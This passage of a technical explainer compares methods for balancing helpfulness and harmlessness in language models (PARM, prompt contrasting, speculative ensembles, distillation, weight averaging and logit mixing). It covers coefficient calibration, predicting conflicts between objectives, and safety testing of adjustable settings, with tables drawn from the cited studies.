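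GenARM needs a separate guide for every objective. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains one guide for all of them. Its adapter has the form BWA, where W is a small matrix between the usual two, B and A. Part of W depends on the target preference, and the rest is the same for all preferences.

1. Choose a target preference at random.
2. Use a linear layer to turn it into the variable part of W, which has only 16 entries in the main experiments.
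3. Measure the guide's loss on each objective's pairs of replies, and average the losses using the target preference.
4. Adjust the adapter and the linear layer to reduce this average, then repeat.

To serve a user, the system sets W from that user's preference and adds the guide's log-probabilities to the frozen model's. If the frozen model has 8 billion parameters and the guide has 1 billion, the parameters take up 18 GB and each token requires 18 billion operations, regardless of the number of objectives.

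Lin and colleagues compared the methods on helpfulness and harmlessness using the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, and *UniARM* later repeated the comparison. The second measure in the table is the average reward, with each objective weighted by the target preference. Higher is better for both measures.

| Method | Hypervolume, Lin and colleagues | Hypervolume, *UniARM* | Preference-weighted reward, Lin and colleagues | Preference-weighted reward, *UniARM* |
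|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.79 | 68.54 | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 89.96 | 88.73 | 2.15 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 97.68 | 0.80 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 108.95 | 2.59 | 2.75 |
| *UniARM*'s method | – | 129.16 | – | 3.58 |

Logit mixing's hypervolume is 29% larger than weight averaging's in both papers, whereas the studies described earlier found near ties. A loose KL penalty, which lets the specialists move further apart, may explain the gap. Lin and colleagues trained the specialists for both methods with DPO and β = 0.01, while Xu and colleagues used 0.1 for their own DPO model. The two papers use the same data and reward models, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

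GenARM has a higher hypervolume than logit mixing, which means its curve covers more area. Its preference-weighted reward is lower, which means its replies fit the requested balance less well. GenARM's score on this second measure is more than twice as high in one paper as in the other.

Small guides are most useful when the base model is too large to tune. Lin and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter guides to steer a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca model. PARM reached a hypervolume of 121.73, compared with 114.76 for GenARM and 96.57 for a version of multi-objective decoding that uses small specialists as guides. Lin and colleagues left out rewarded soups because it would have required training two 65-billion-parameter models.

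### Measured generation times

Lin and colleagues and *UniARM* also timed the methods with three objectives. Lin and colleagues used guides with 1.1 billion parameters and a base model with 7 billion, on an Nvidia A40 processor. *UniARM* used guides with 7 billion and a base with 13 billion, on an A800.

| Method | Small guides, 512 tokens | Large guides, 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective decoding with small specialists | 59.0 s | – |
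| GenARM, three guides | 48.4 s | 18.6 s |
| PARM, one guide | 39.0 s | 8.7 s |
| *UniARM*'s method, one guide | – | 8.7 s |

Lin and colleagues say PARM helps make inference faster by a factor equal to the number of objectives, here three. The measured speed-up over GenARM was 1.24 with small guides and 2.14 with large ones. The factor of three applies only to the guides, because the base model takes the same time in either method. With small guides, GenARM runs 10.3 billion parameters per token and PARM runs 8.1 billion, a ratio of 1.27, close to the measured speed-up.

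PARM took about 70 milliseconds per token in both experiments, several times longer than the memory-reading limit in the worked example suggests for models of this size. Both papers built their systems on a training library for research, so the times are better evidence of the methods' relative speeds than of how fast they would run in a commercial service. Neither table includes a merged model.

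Token-level guides are much faster than methods that generate a continuation to score each candidate token. Xu and colleagues generated 128 tokens in 7.3 seconds with a base model and one guide, each with 7 billion parameters. Transfer-Q, which extends ten candidate tokens by 20 tokens each and scores the results, took 130.5 seconds.

### Contrasting prompts on one model

*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the specialists with different prompts to a single model. Its method, MCA, prepares two prompts for each objective and compares their effects.

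1. Have a model write several replies to a few questions, and score them with the objective's reward model.
2. Use the best and worst replies as examples to produce even better and worse ones.
3. Ask a large commercial model to turn the extremes into two sets of instructions: an expert prompt that encourages good replies and an adversarial prompt that encourages bad ones.
4. At each token, run the model with both prompts and divide the probabilities under the expert prompt by those under the adversarial prompt.
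5. Average these ratios over the objectives according to the target preference, and choose from the tokens that are reasonably likely under the expert prompt.

MCA averages ratios of probabilities instead of their logarithms, so the derivation behind logit mixing does not apply to it.

Fu and colleagues compared prompting with specialist tuning on one objective at a time. The scores below come from reward models, and higher is better.

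| Model | Objective | Untuned | Untuned with MCA | Tuned specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Helpfulness | 1.43 | 1.76 | 1.85 |
| Phi-2 | Harmlessness | −0.53 | −0.20 | −0.41 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Helpfulness | 0.47 | 1.03 | 2.68 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Harmlessness | −0.17 | −0.03 | 2.77 |

For the small Phi-2 model, prompting did about as well as tuning. For Llama 2, prompting achieved a quarter of tuning's improvement in helpfulness and about 5% of its improvement in harmlessness. MCA can also be added to tuned models, and it moved the trade-off curves of merged Phi-2 models outwards.

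MCA avoids training and keeps only one model in memory, but each prompt needs its own pass and cache. With three objectives, it needs six passes per token, or four if the objectives share one adversarial prompt, as in one of the experiments. For an 8-billion-parameter model, four passes take 64 billion operations per token, more than mixing the outputs of three specialists. MCA is therefore best suited to trying out a new objective before training a specialist for it.

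### Speculative decoding

A language model can check several tokens in one pass almost as quickly as it can produce one, because it reads its parameters only once in either case. Speculative decoding uses this to speed up a large model by having a small model propose several tokens, which the large one then checks together. *Speculative Ensemble* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to output mixing.

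1. The helpful specialist proposes a few tokens, one at a time.
2. The harmless specialist reads them all in a single pass and computes its own probabilities at each position.
3. The system calculates the mixed probability r of each proposed token and compares it with the helpful specialist's probability q. It accepts the token if r is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability r/q.
4. At the first rejection, the system discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the tokens that the mix makes more likely than the helpful specialist does, in proportion to the difference.
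5. If the system accepts every token, the harmless specialist has already computed its prediction for the next one. That prediction becomes the next proposal, and the specialists swap roles.

The method produces replies with exactly the same distribution as those from ordinary output mixing, so it does not reduce quality. It works for both logit mixing and probability averaging.

The speed-up depends on how often the system accepts a proposal. If the specialists are the same size and take turns proposing one token, each token needs an average of 2 − A passes instead of 2, where A is the acceptance rate. At a rate of 80%, generation is 1.67 times as fast. Even if the system accepts every proposal, generation is only twice as fast, which matches the speed of one model.

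With probability averaging, the acceptance rate is never lower than the proposing specialist's coefficient, but logit mixing doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier example with "Sure", "Sorry" and "That", the system would accept the helpful specialist's proposal 55.5% of the time under probability averaging and about 44% under logit mixing. Specialists probably agree more often later in a reply, so most tokens should be generated faster than the first.

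Fu and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.34 to 1.85 times for weighted ensembles, using pairs and trios of models on tasks such as coding and summarising. Speed-ups for contrastive decoding, which subtracts one model's logits from another's, were 1.11 to 2.23 times. Those models were not specialists tuned for conflicting objectives, which might disagree more. The method also requires the models to share a vocabulary, although *When to Ensemble* (2025) extends it to models that tokenise text differently.

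Speculative decoding reduces waiting time but not memory or arithmetic, since every specialist still has to process every token and rejected proposals waste computation. It therefore helps most when full specialists run one after another on a lightly used server. If the specialists are adapters in one batch, they already share each read of the base model's weights, so speculative decoding saves much less time.

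### Distilling a mix into one model

If the company settles on one balance, it can train a single model to imitate the mix, which is called distillation.

1. Choose the coefficients by testing the mix on held-out prompts.
2. Have the mix write replies to a large set of prompts, and record its probabilities at each token.
3. Start a new model from the merged specialists or the reference model.
4. Train it to reduce the KL divergence between the mix's probabilities and its own at each token.
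5. Let the new model write its own replies, and compare them with the mix's on every objective.

The distilled model needs 16 GB of memory and one pass per token, like a merged model. Unlike merging, distillation can combine specialists whose parameters don't correspond, because it uses only their outputs. The distilled model will learn the mix's mistakes, including any caused by mixing one token at a time.

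For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, or 48 billion for the new model. Generating each training token with the mix takes another 48 billion. The distilled model saves 32 billion operations on each token it serves, so the savings equal the computation used for distillation after it has served three times as many tokens as it trained on. With 40,000 training replies of 500 tokens each, the company would reach that point after about 120,000 replies of the same length. This estimate ignores prompt processing and any failed training runs, and changing the balance later would require distilling again.

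## How closely the behaviour follows the chosen coefficients

Equal coefficients rarely give two objectives equal importance in a combined model. In the invented curves for methods P and Q in the first section, a user who cared equally about both objectives did best with a coefficient of 0.5 under P and 0.75 under Q. A developer can predict part of this difference from the specialists' scores and training settings, and find the rest by testing.

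A target preference is an exchange rate between scores. If helpfulness has an importance of 0.75 and harmlessness 0.25, the user would give up a point of helpfulness only in return for at least three points of harmlessness. An importance of 0.75 doesn't mean that the model should answer 75% of risky questions.

### Curvature and weight averaging

Rame and colleagues work out the best coefficients for a simple case, in which each reward falls with the square of the distance from its own specialist:

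Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ · ‖θ − θᵢ‖².

The curvature ηᵢ sets how steeply reward Rᵢ falls as the model moves away from its specialist. The combined reward u₁R₁ + u₂R₂ is highest where its slope is zero, at a weighted average of the specialists with coefficients proportional to uᵢηᵢ, the preference times the curvature. With equal preferences and curvatures of 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, the best coefficients are 0.75 and 0.25. Helpfulness gets the larger coefficient because its reward falls faster. If the specialists are one unit apart, equal coefficients lower helpfulness by 0.75 points and harmlessness by 0.25, a total of 1. The best coefficients lower them by about 0.19 and 0.56, a total of 0.75.

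The developer can estimate the ratio of the curvatures by scoring the two specialists. In this model, their helpfulness scores differ by η₁ times the squared distance between them, and their harmlessness scores by η₂ times the same squared distance. Each coefficient should therefore be proportional to the preference for that objective times the score gap on it. For P and Q, the specialists differ by 7 points in helpfulness and 8 in harmlessness, so with equal preferences the harmlessness coefficient should be 8/15, or about 0.53. That is close to P's best setting but far from Q's, and Q's scores do not follow the quadratic pattern.

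A reward can also be steeper in some directions than in others. The best model then needs a different coefficient for each direction, but an ordinary merge has only one. In the two-parameter example from Xie and colleagues, an equal average falls 0.9 short of the best possible reward. The specialists' scores differ by 8 on one reward and 20 on the other, so the rule gives the second specialist a coefficient of 20/28, or 0.71. This reduces the shortfall to 0.26, the lowest any single coefficient can achieve.

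Rame and colleagues prove a limit on this remaining shortfall. With equal preferences and equal gaps between the specialists' scores, the shortfall is at most 6% of the gap if the two rewards' curvatures differ by no more than a factor of three in any direction. The limit rises to 17% for a factor of ten and never exceeds 25%.

The simplest choice, a coefficient equal to the preference, sometimes works well. In the image-captioning experiment, it came close to the best result for every preference between the two scores. But Shi and colleagues warn that the relation between preferences and merging coefficients can be complicated. For example, when Rame and colleagues merged image-generation specialists for two measures of beauty, giving the second specialist a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2 raised both scores above those of the first specialist. Even a user who cared only about the first measure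 would therefore have done better by giving the second specialist a small coefficient.

### Reward scales and penalties in logit mixing

With logit mixing, the coefficients must correct for unequal KL penalties and reward scales. The scales matter because users rarely state preferences in the rewards' own units. A person who calls two objectives equally important probably means that a typical improvement in one matters as much as a typical improvement in the other, but those improvements may be 2 points on one reward model and half a point on the other.

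Let sᵢ be the scale of reward i, such as the standard deviation of its scores over the reference model's replies, and βᵢ the penalty used to train specialist i. If the preference uᵢ refers to rewards divided by their scales, the derivation behind logit mixing gives coefficients proportional to

uᵢ · βᵢ / sᵢ.

Suppose both penalties are 0.1, and the standard deviation is 2 for helpfulness scores and 0.5 for harmlessness scores. A user who values the two equally then needs coefficients of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, because equal coefficients would make a typical improvement in helpfulness count four times as much as one in harmlessness. If the harmlessness specialist had trained under a looser penalty of 0.05, the correct coefficients would be one third for helpfulness and two thirds for harmlessness.

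Rescaling the coefficients to add up to one also determines how far the mix moves from the reference model. In the last example, the mix matches a model trained on the rescaled rewards with a penalty of 0.075. A developer who wants a different penalty can add the reference model to the mix, using the earlier formula with βᵢ/sᵢ in place of βᵢ.

GRPO already rescales the rewards, so dividing by the scale again would overcorrect for specialists trained with it. The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum, so a specialist stopped early will have less effect than its penalty suggests. The corrected coefficients are therefore a good starting point for a test.

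### Calibrating the coefficients

The following procedure works for both methods. It needs a set of prompts not used in training, with about the same mix of ordinary and risky requests that the service will receive.

1. Divide the prompts into two halves.
2. On one half, run the combination with coefficients of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, using the decoding settings planned for the service. Score the replies on every objective, and record their length and how often they repeat phrases.
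3. Check that each score moves steadily in one direction. If a score reverses by more than the noise can explain, read the replies on both sides of the reversal.
4. Fit a smooth curve to each objective's scores. A quadratic is often enough for a merge of closely related specialists.
5. Multiply the fitted scores by the target preference, add them up and choose the coefficient with the highest total.
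6. Test that coefficient on the other half of the prompts.

The setting with the highest measured total often scored too high by chance. Fitting a curve reduces this effect, and the last step checks for what remains of it.

Some developers will have a minimum requirement instead of a preference. Suppose the medicine company uses method Q and needs a harmlessness score of at least 8. Harmlessness is 6 at a coefficient of 0.5 and 9 at 0.75, so linear interpolation gives a required coefficient of about 0.67. The same method gives a predicted helpfulness score of 5.3, which the company can check in the last step.

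With three or more objectives, a full sweep requires testing many combinations of coefficients. The developer can instead start from the coefficients given by the formulas and test a few points around them. The developer needs to recalibrate for a new group of users, because a coefficient that suits worried parents may produce a different balance on questions from pharmacists.

### Which objectives need a control

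Calibration is worth the effort only if the objectives conflict. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested whether a developer can predict such conflicts before training. They used MODPO, a variant of DPO that trains a separate model for each balance of objectives. For each model, they gave a chosen share of the training objective to helpfulness and the rest to another quality.

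For each pair of objectives, the study measured how often the two favour different replies in the training data (the conflict rate) and whether the reference model's more helpful replies also score higher on the other objective (the correlation). It then trained models at five or six settings and counted those that beat the reference model on both objectives.

| Objective paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Settings that improved both |
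|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| Coherence | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| Complexity | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| Longer replies | −0.16 | 23% | 1 of 6 |
| Shorter replies | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| Honesty | 0.85 | 18% | None |
| Following instructions | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| Truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | None |

The first five rows use HelpSteer, a dataset scored by people, and the measurements predicted the results fairly well. The last three use UltraFeedback, which was scored by GPT-4. In those three rows, the high correlations suggested that both objectives would improve, but the second got worse at every setting.

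Most of the UltraFeedback models wrote long, repetitive replies, some averaging more than 900 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the replies with a repetition penalty, the average length fell by 59% and the scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The models for honesty and for following instructions then beat the reference model on both objectives at every setting. Truthfulness still fell short, at 0.54 to 0.57 against the reference model's 0.60. The apparent conflict therefore came at least partly from how the models generated text. Tsoi and Dönmez caution that the same reward model scored both sets of replies, so they cannot tell whether the replies improved or the reward model just gives repetitive text lower scores.

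They recommend giving users a control only for objectives with a high conflict rate and a low correlation, and only after checking length and repetition. Neither measurement is enough alone. When they trained the second reward model only on pairs of replies where helpfulness and following instructions disagreed, the result was close to a trade-off but not one. For the medicine company, this means correct doses and helpful answers probably belong in one well-trained model, while the balance between answering and refusing may need a control.

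Their models for shorter replies also show that a control can act unevenly. The average reply grew from 41 words to 46 as helpfulness's share of training rose from 0.1 to 0.2, and from 125 words to 217 as the share rose from 0.6 to 0.8. A slider marked with the raw setting would seem to have almost no effect near the low end and a large effect further along.

### Merging between trained settings

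Tsoi and Dönmez also tested whether developers who have trained models at a few balances can reach intermediate balances without more training. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, they trained adapters for helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness shares of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For targets halfway between these shares, they compared an equal merge of the two neighbouring adapters with the nearest trained adapter. Both neighbours were equally near, so they used the one with the lower helpfulness share. They judged each option by how closely its scores matched those of a model trained directly at the target.

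The table gives average scores over 700 test items. A higher reward means more helpful replies, and a lower cost means less harmful ones.

| Helpfulness share | Trained directly: reward, cost | Merged: reward, cost | Nearest trained model: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22, 2.53 | −0.90, −0.29 | −2.24, −2.37 |
| 0.3 | 1.24, 5.54 | 1.41, 4.37 | 0.99, 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 3.46, 7.94 | 3.51, 8.09 | 2.42, 5.82 |
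| 0.7 | 3.54, 10.58 | 5.09, 10.86 | 4.47, 9.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75, 11.97 | 6.81, 12.42 | 5.80, 11.76 |

With the target of 0.5 left out, the merged models differed from the directly trained ones by an average of 1.11 in reward and 1.18 in cost. The nearest trained model differed by 1.06 and 2.32, or by 2.01 and 2.79 when there were only three trained settings to choose from (0, 0.5 and 1). Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that merging comes closest overall but does not reliably reproduce direct training. They could not detect a difference between the merged and directly trained models in half of the ten comparisons.

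The result for the nearest model depends partly on the rule for ties. If the researchers had chosen the upper neighbour each time, the average difference in cost would have been 0.78, smaller than for merging, and the difference in reward would have risen to 2.10.

A difference between a merged model and the directly trained one is also not necessarily a fault in the merged model, because some of the directly trained models are poor standards to match. Those trained at shares of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1 are less helpful and more harmful than those trained at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. At a share of 0.3, the merged model does better than the directly trained one on both scores. Each directly trained model comes from a single run, so chance may explain these reversals.

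Merging gives steadier control than direct training. Every merged model scores between its two neighbours on both reward and cost, so both scores rise at every step from 0 to 1 if the developer fills the gaps by merging. If the developer fills them with directly trained models, the reward falls twice.

These merges are easier than most in this field, because neighbouring adapters were trained on nearly the same objective. The experiment did not merge the two extreme models, try unequal coefficients or test output mixing. The researchers also averaged the adapters tensor by tensor, which normally means averaging their two factors separately, and that may have added some error.

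### Coefficients outside zero to one

A coefficient above one moves the combination beyond a specialist and requires a negative coefficient for another model. Shi and colleagues tested such settings and found that logit mixing stayed fluent where weight averaging degenerated. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from weight averaging when the two models differed in one well-controlled way.

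Researchers used reinforcement learning to train two models to solve programming-contest problems, one with a loose reward and one with a strict reward. The loose reward was given for any program that passed the small tests, even a slow one. The strict reward also required the program to pass large tests within time and memory limits. Both models started from the same parameters and practised on the same problems. The researchers then averaged the two models' parameters, giving the strict model coefficients both inside and outside the usual range.

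A 32-billion-parameter model that could run code while it worked solved almost the same share of hard problems for coefficients from −0.5 to 1.5. As the coefficient rose over that range, fewer programs ran out of time or memory, but more gave wrong answers. Outside that range, the models often reached their token limit before producing a usable program. The stable range was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model, especially at negative coefficients.

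The Taylor argument helps explain the limits, because the factor ½a(1−a) in its error term is three times as large in magnitude at −0.5 and 1.5 as at the midpoint. But even at 2, the merged model was useful on the problems it could solve. On the 141 problems that both models solved, its programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on average. Where the strict model's programs took more than a second, the speed-up was 1.30.

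The average score stayed flat across the range of coefficients, but results on individual problems changed a lot. The merged models solved 24% of the hard problems at every setting, 29% at none, and the other 47% at only some. A developer who extrapolates should therefore compare replies prompt by prompt, even if the average score has barely moved.

When specialists have conflicting objectives, it matters which model gets the negative coefficient. Under logit mixing, coefficients of 1.5 for the harmless specialist and −0.5 for the helpful one are optimal for a user who wants 1.5 times the harmlessness reward minus half the helpfulness reward. The mix would be more harmless partly by being less helpful. Giving the negative coefficient to the reference model instead strengthens harmlessness without penalising helpfulness. Zheng and colleagues could safely move away from their loose model because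 the loose reward encouraged the behaviour they wanted to remove.

Negative coefficients also make the mixed output sensitive to very small probabilities. Suppose both specialists give a sensible token a probability of 0.5, while the harmless specialist gives a nonsensical token 0.001 and the helpful one gives it 0.000001. With coefficients of 1.5 for the harmless specialist and −0.5 for the helpful one, the nonsensical token becomes about 6% as likely as the sensible one, although both specialists would rarely choose it. Restricting the choice to tokens with a reasonably high probability under the harmless specialist avoids this problem.

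### Coefficients that vary with the prompt

A single coefficient applies the same balance between objectives to every prompt, whether it is a request for a recipe or a question about poison. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu and colleagues instead train a small network that sets the balance based on the prompt.

1. Take a dataset of prompts with the reply that people preferred for each.
2. Score every preferred reply with all the reward models.
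3. Apply softmax to the scores for each reply, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one.
4. Train the network to predict these numbers from the prompt alone.

The idea is that people preferred a reply because it balanced the objectives well for that prompt, so its scores indicate a good balance. The network can supply a default balance for users who state no preference. During training, it can also choose the balance for each prompt, replacing a fixed or random one.

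However, a high score does not always mean that an objective matters. Almost any good answer to a request for a recipe is harmless, so it gets a high harmlessness score, and the network learns to emphasise harmlessness where it is least needed. The shares also depend on the reward models' scales. If one model gives every reply 2 points more than another does, softmax at its standard setting makes the first objective's share about 7.4 times the second's on every prompt. The developer should at least put the rewards on a common scale before step 3.

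Liu and colleagues offer a proof that balances chosen for each prompt outperform fixed ones. The best possible choices can't do worse than a fixed balance, since they could use that same balance for every prompt, but a trained network can choose badly. Under logit mixing with perfect specialists, a user whose preference is the same for every prompt needs the same coefficients for every prompt. Changing them helps only if the user wants different balances for different prompts, or if the changes make up for faults in the specialists. Under weight averaging, changing them can also help because the curvature of the rewards can differ between prompts.

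### Coefficients that vary within a reply

With output mixing, a developer can change the coefficients at any token. For example, the harmless specialist could have a large coefficient for the first few tokens, which usually determine whether the reply answers or refuses, and a smaller one afterwards. The change takes effect immediately because each specialist has processed the same text and keeps its own cache.

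Weight averaging is less suited to changing the coefficients partway through a text, because the model computed the cached keys and values with the old coefficients. After a change, the new model must either reprocess all the text so far or continue from a cache that no longer matches its parameters.

Changing the coefficients during a reply also has risks. If the harmless specialist controls only the opening, the reply may begin with a caution and then give dangerous instructions anyway. *Collab*, which chooses a specialist's token at each step, reduces this risk by estimating how the rest of the reply will turn out.

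*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding* chooses coefficients at each step to protect the worst-served objective and needs no target preference from the user. But this can make the total score considerably lower. For method Q, the lower of the two scores is highest at a setting of 0.5, where both are 6. At 0.75, the scores are 5 and 9, so the total is two points higher but the lower score drops by one point.

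Choosing by the worst objective also requires scores with a common zero. Adding 3 points to every harmlessness score does not affect a choice based on a weighted total, but it can change which objective seems worst and therefore which reply is chosen. A developer can apply the worst-objective rule without a special decoding method by calibrating one fixed coefficient to maximise the lower of the two scores. This also works for weight averaging.

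### Testing before release

A merged model with settled coefficients is one fixed model, so the company can release the same file it tested. A logit mix with fixed coefficients is just as testable, but its coefficients are settings in the serving software, where a mistake or an intruder could change them. Logit mixing also requires the server to hold the helpful specialist, which answers the poisoner in full, while the company can serve a merged model without it.

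Under either method, letting users choose the balance means more settings to test. Weighting three objectives in steps of one tenth gives 66 possible settings. If the company tests each setting on 2,000 risky prompts, it needs 132,000 replies, compared with 2,000 for a single setting. More settings also give more chances for a bad one to pass. Suppose every setting gives a dangerous answer to one risky prompt in a thousand, and the company approves any setting with no dangerous answers in its test. Each setting then has about a 13.5% chance of passing, so about nine of the 66 would pass by luck.

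With logit mixing, the log-probability of any given reply to a given prompt is a concave function of the coefficient, because the mixed logits are linear in the coefficient and the log of the softmax total, which is subtracted from them, is convex. The probability of that reply at any setting between two others is therefore at least as high as the lower of its probabilities at those two. If the mix gives a particular refusal message at least 99% of the time at coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6, it does so everywhere between them. The guarantee covers a single wording, so it is weaker for a model that refuses in many different ways. Weight averaging has no such guarantee, because its logits can change nonlinearly between the tested settings.

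A system that chooses coefficients for each prompt is also fixed if nobody updates the network that chooses them. The company can test the whole system as it would a single model, but it must also consider users who word a dangerous request so that the network gives the harmless specialist a small coefficient. Setting a minimum for that coefficient limits the damage, and the company can run its safety tests at that minimum.

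The company could offer two presets, one for the public and one for hospital pharmacists, as a middle option between one fixed model and a free choice of coefficients. It would calibrate each preset on questions from the group it serves and test each as a separate release.
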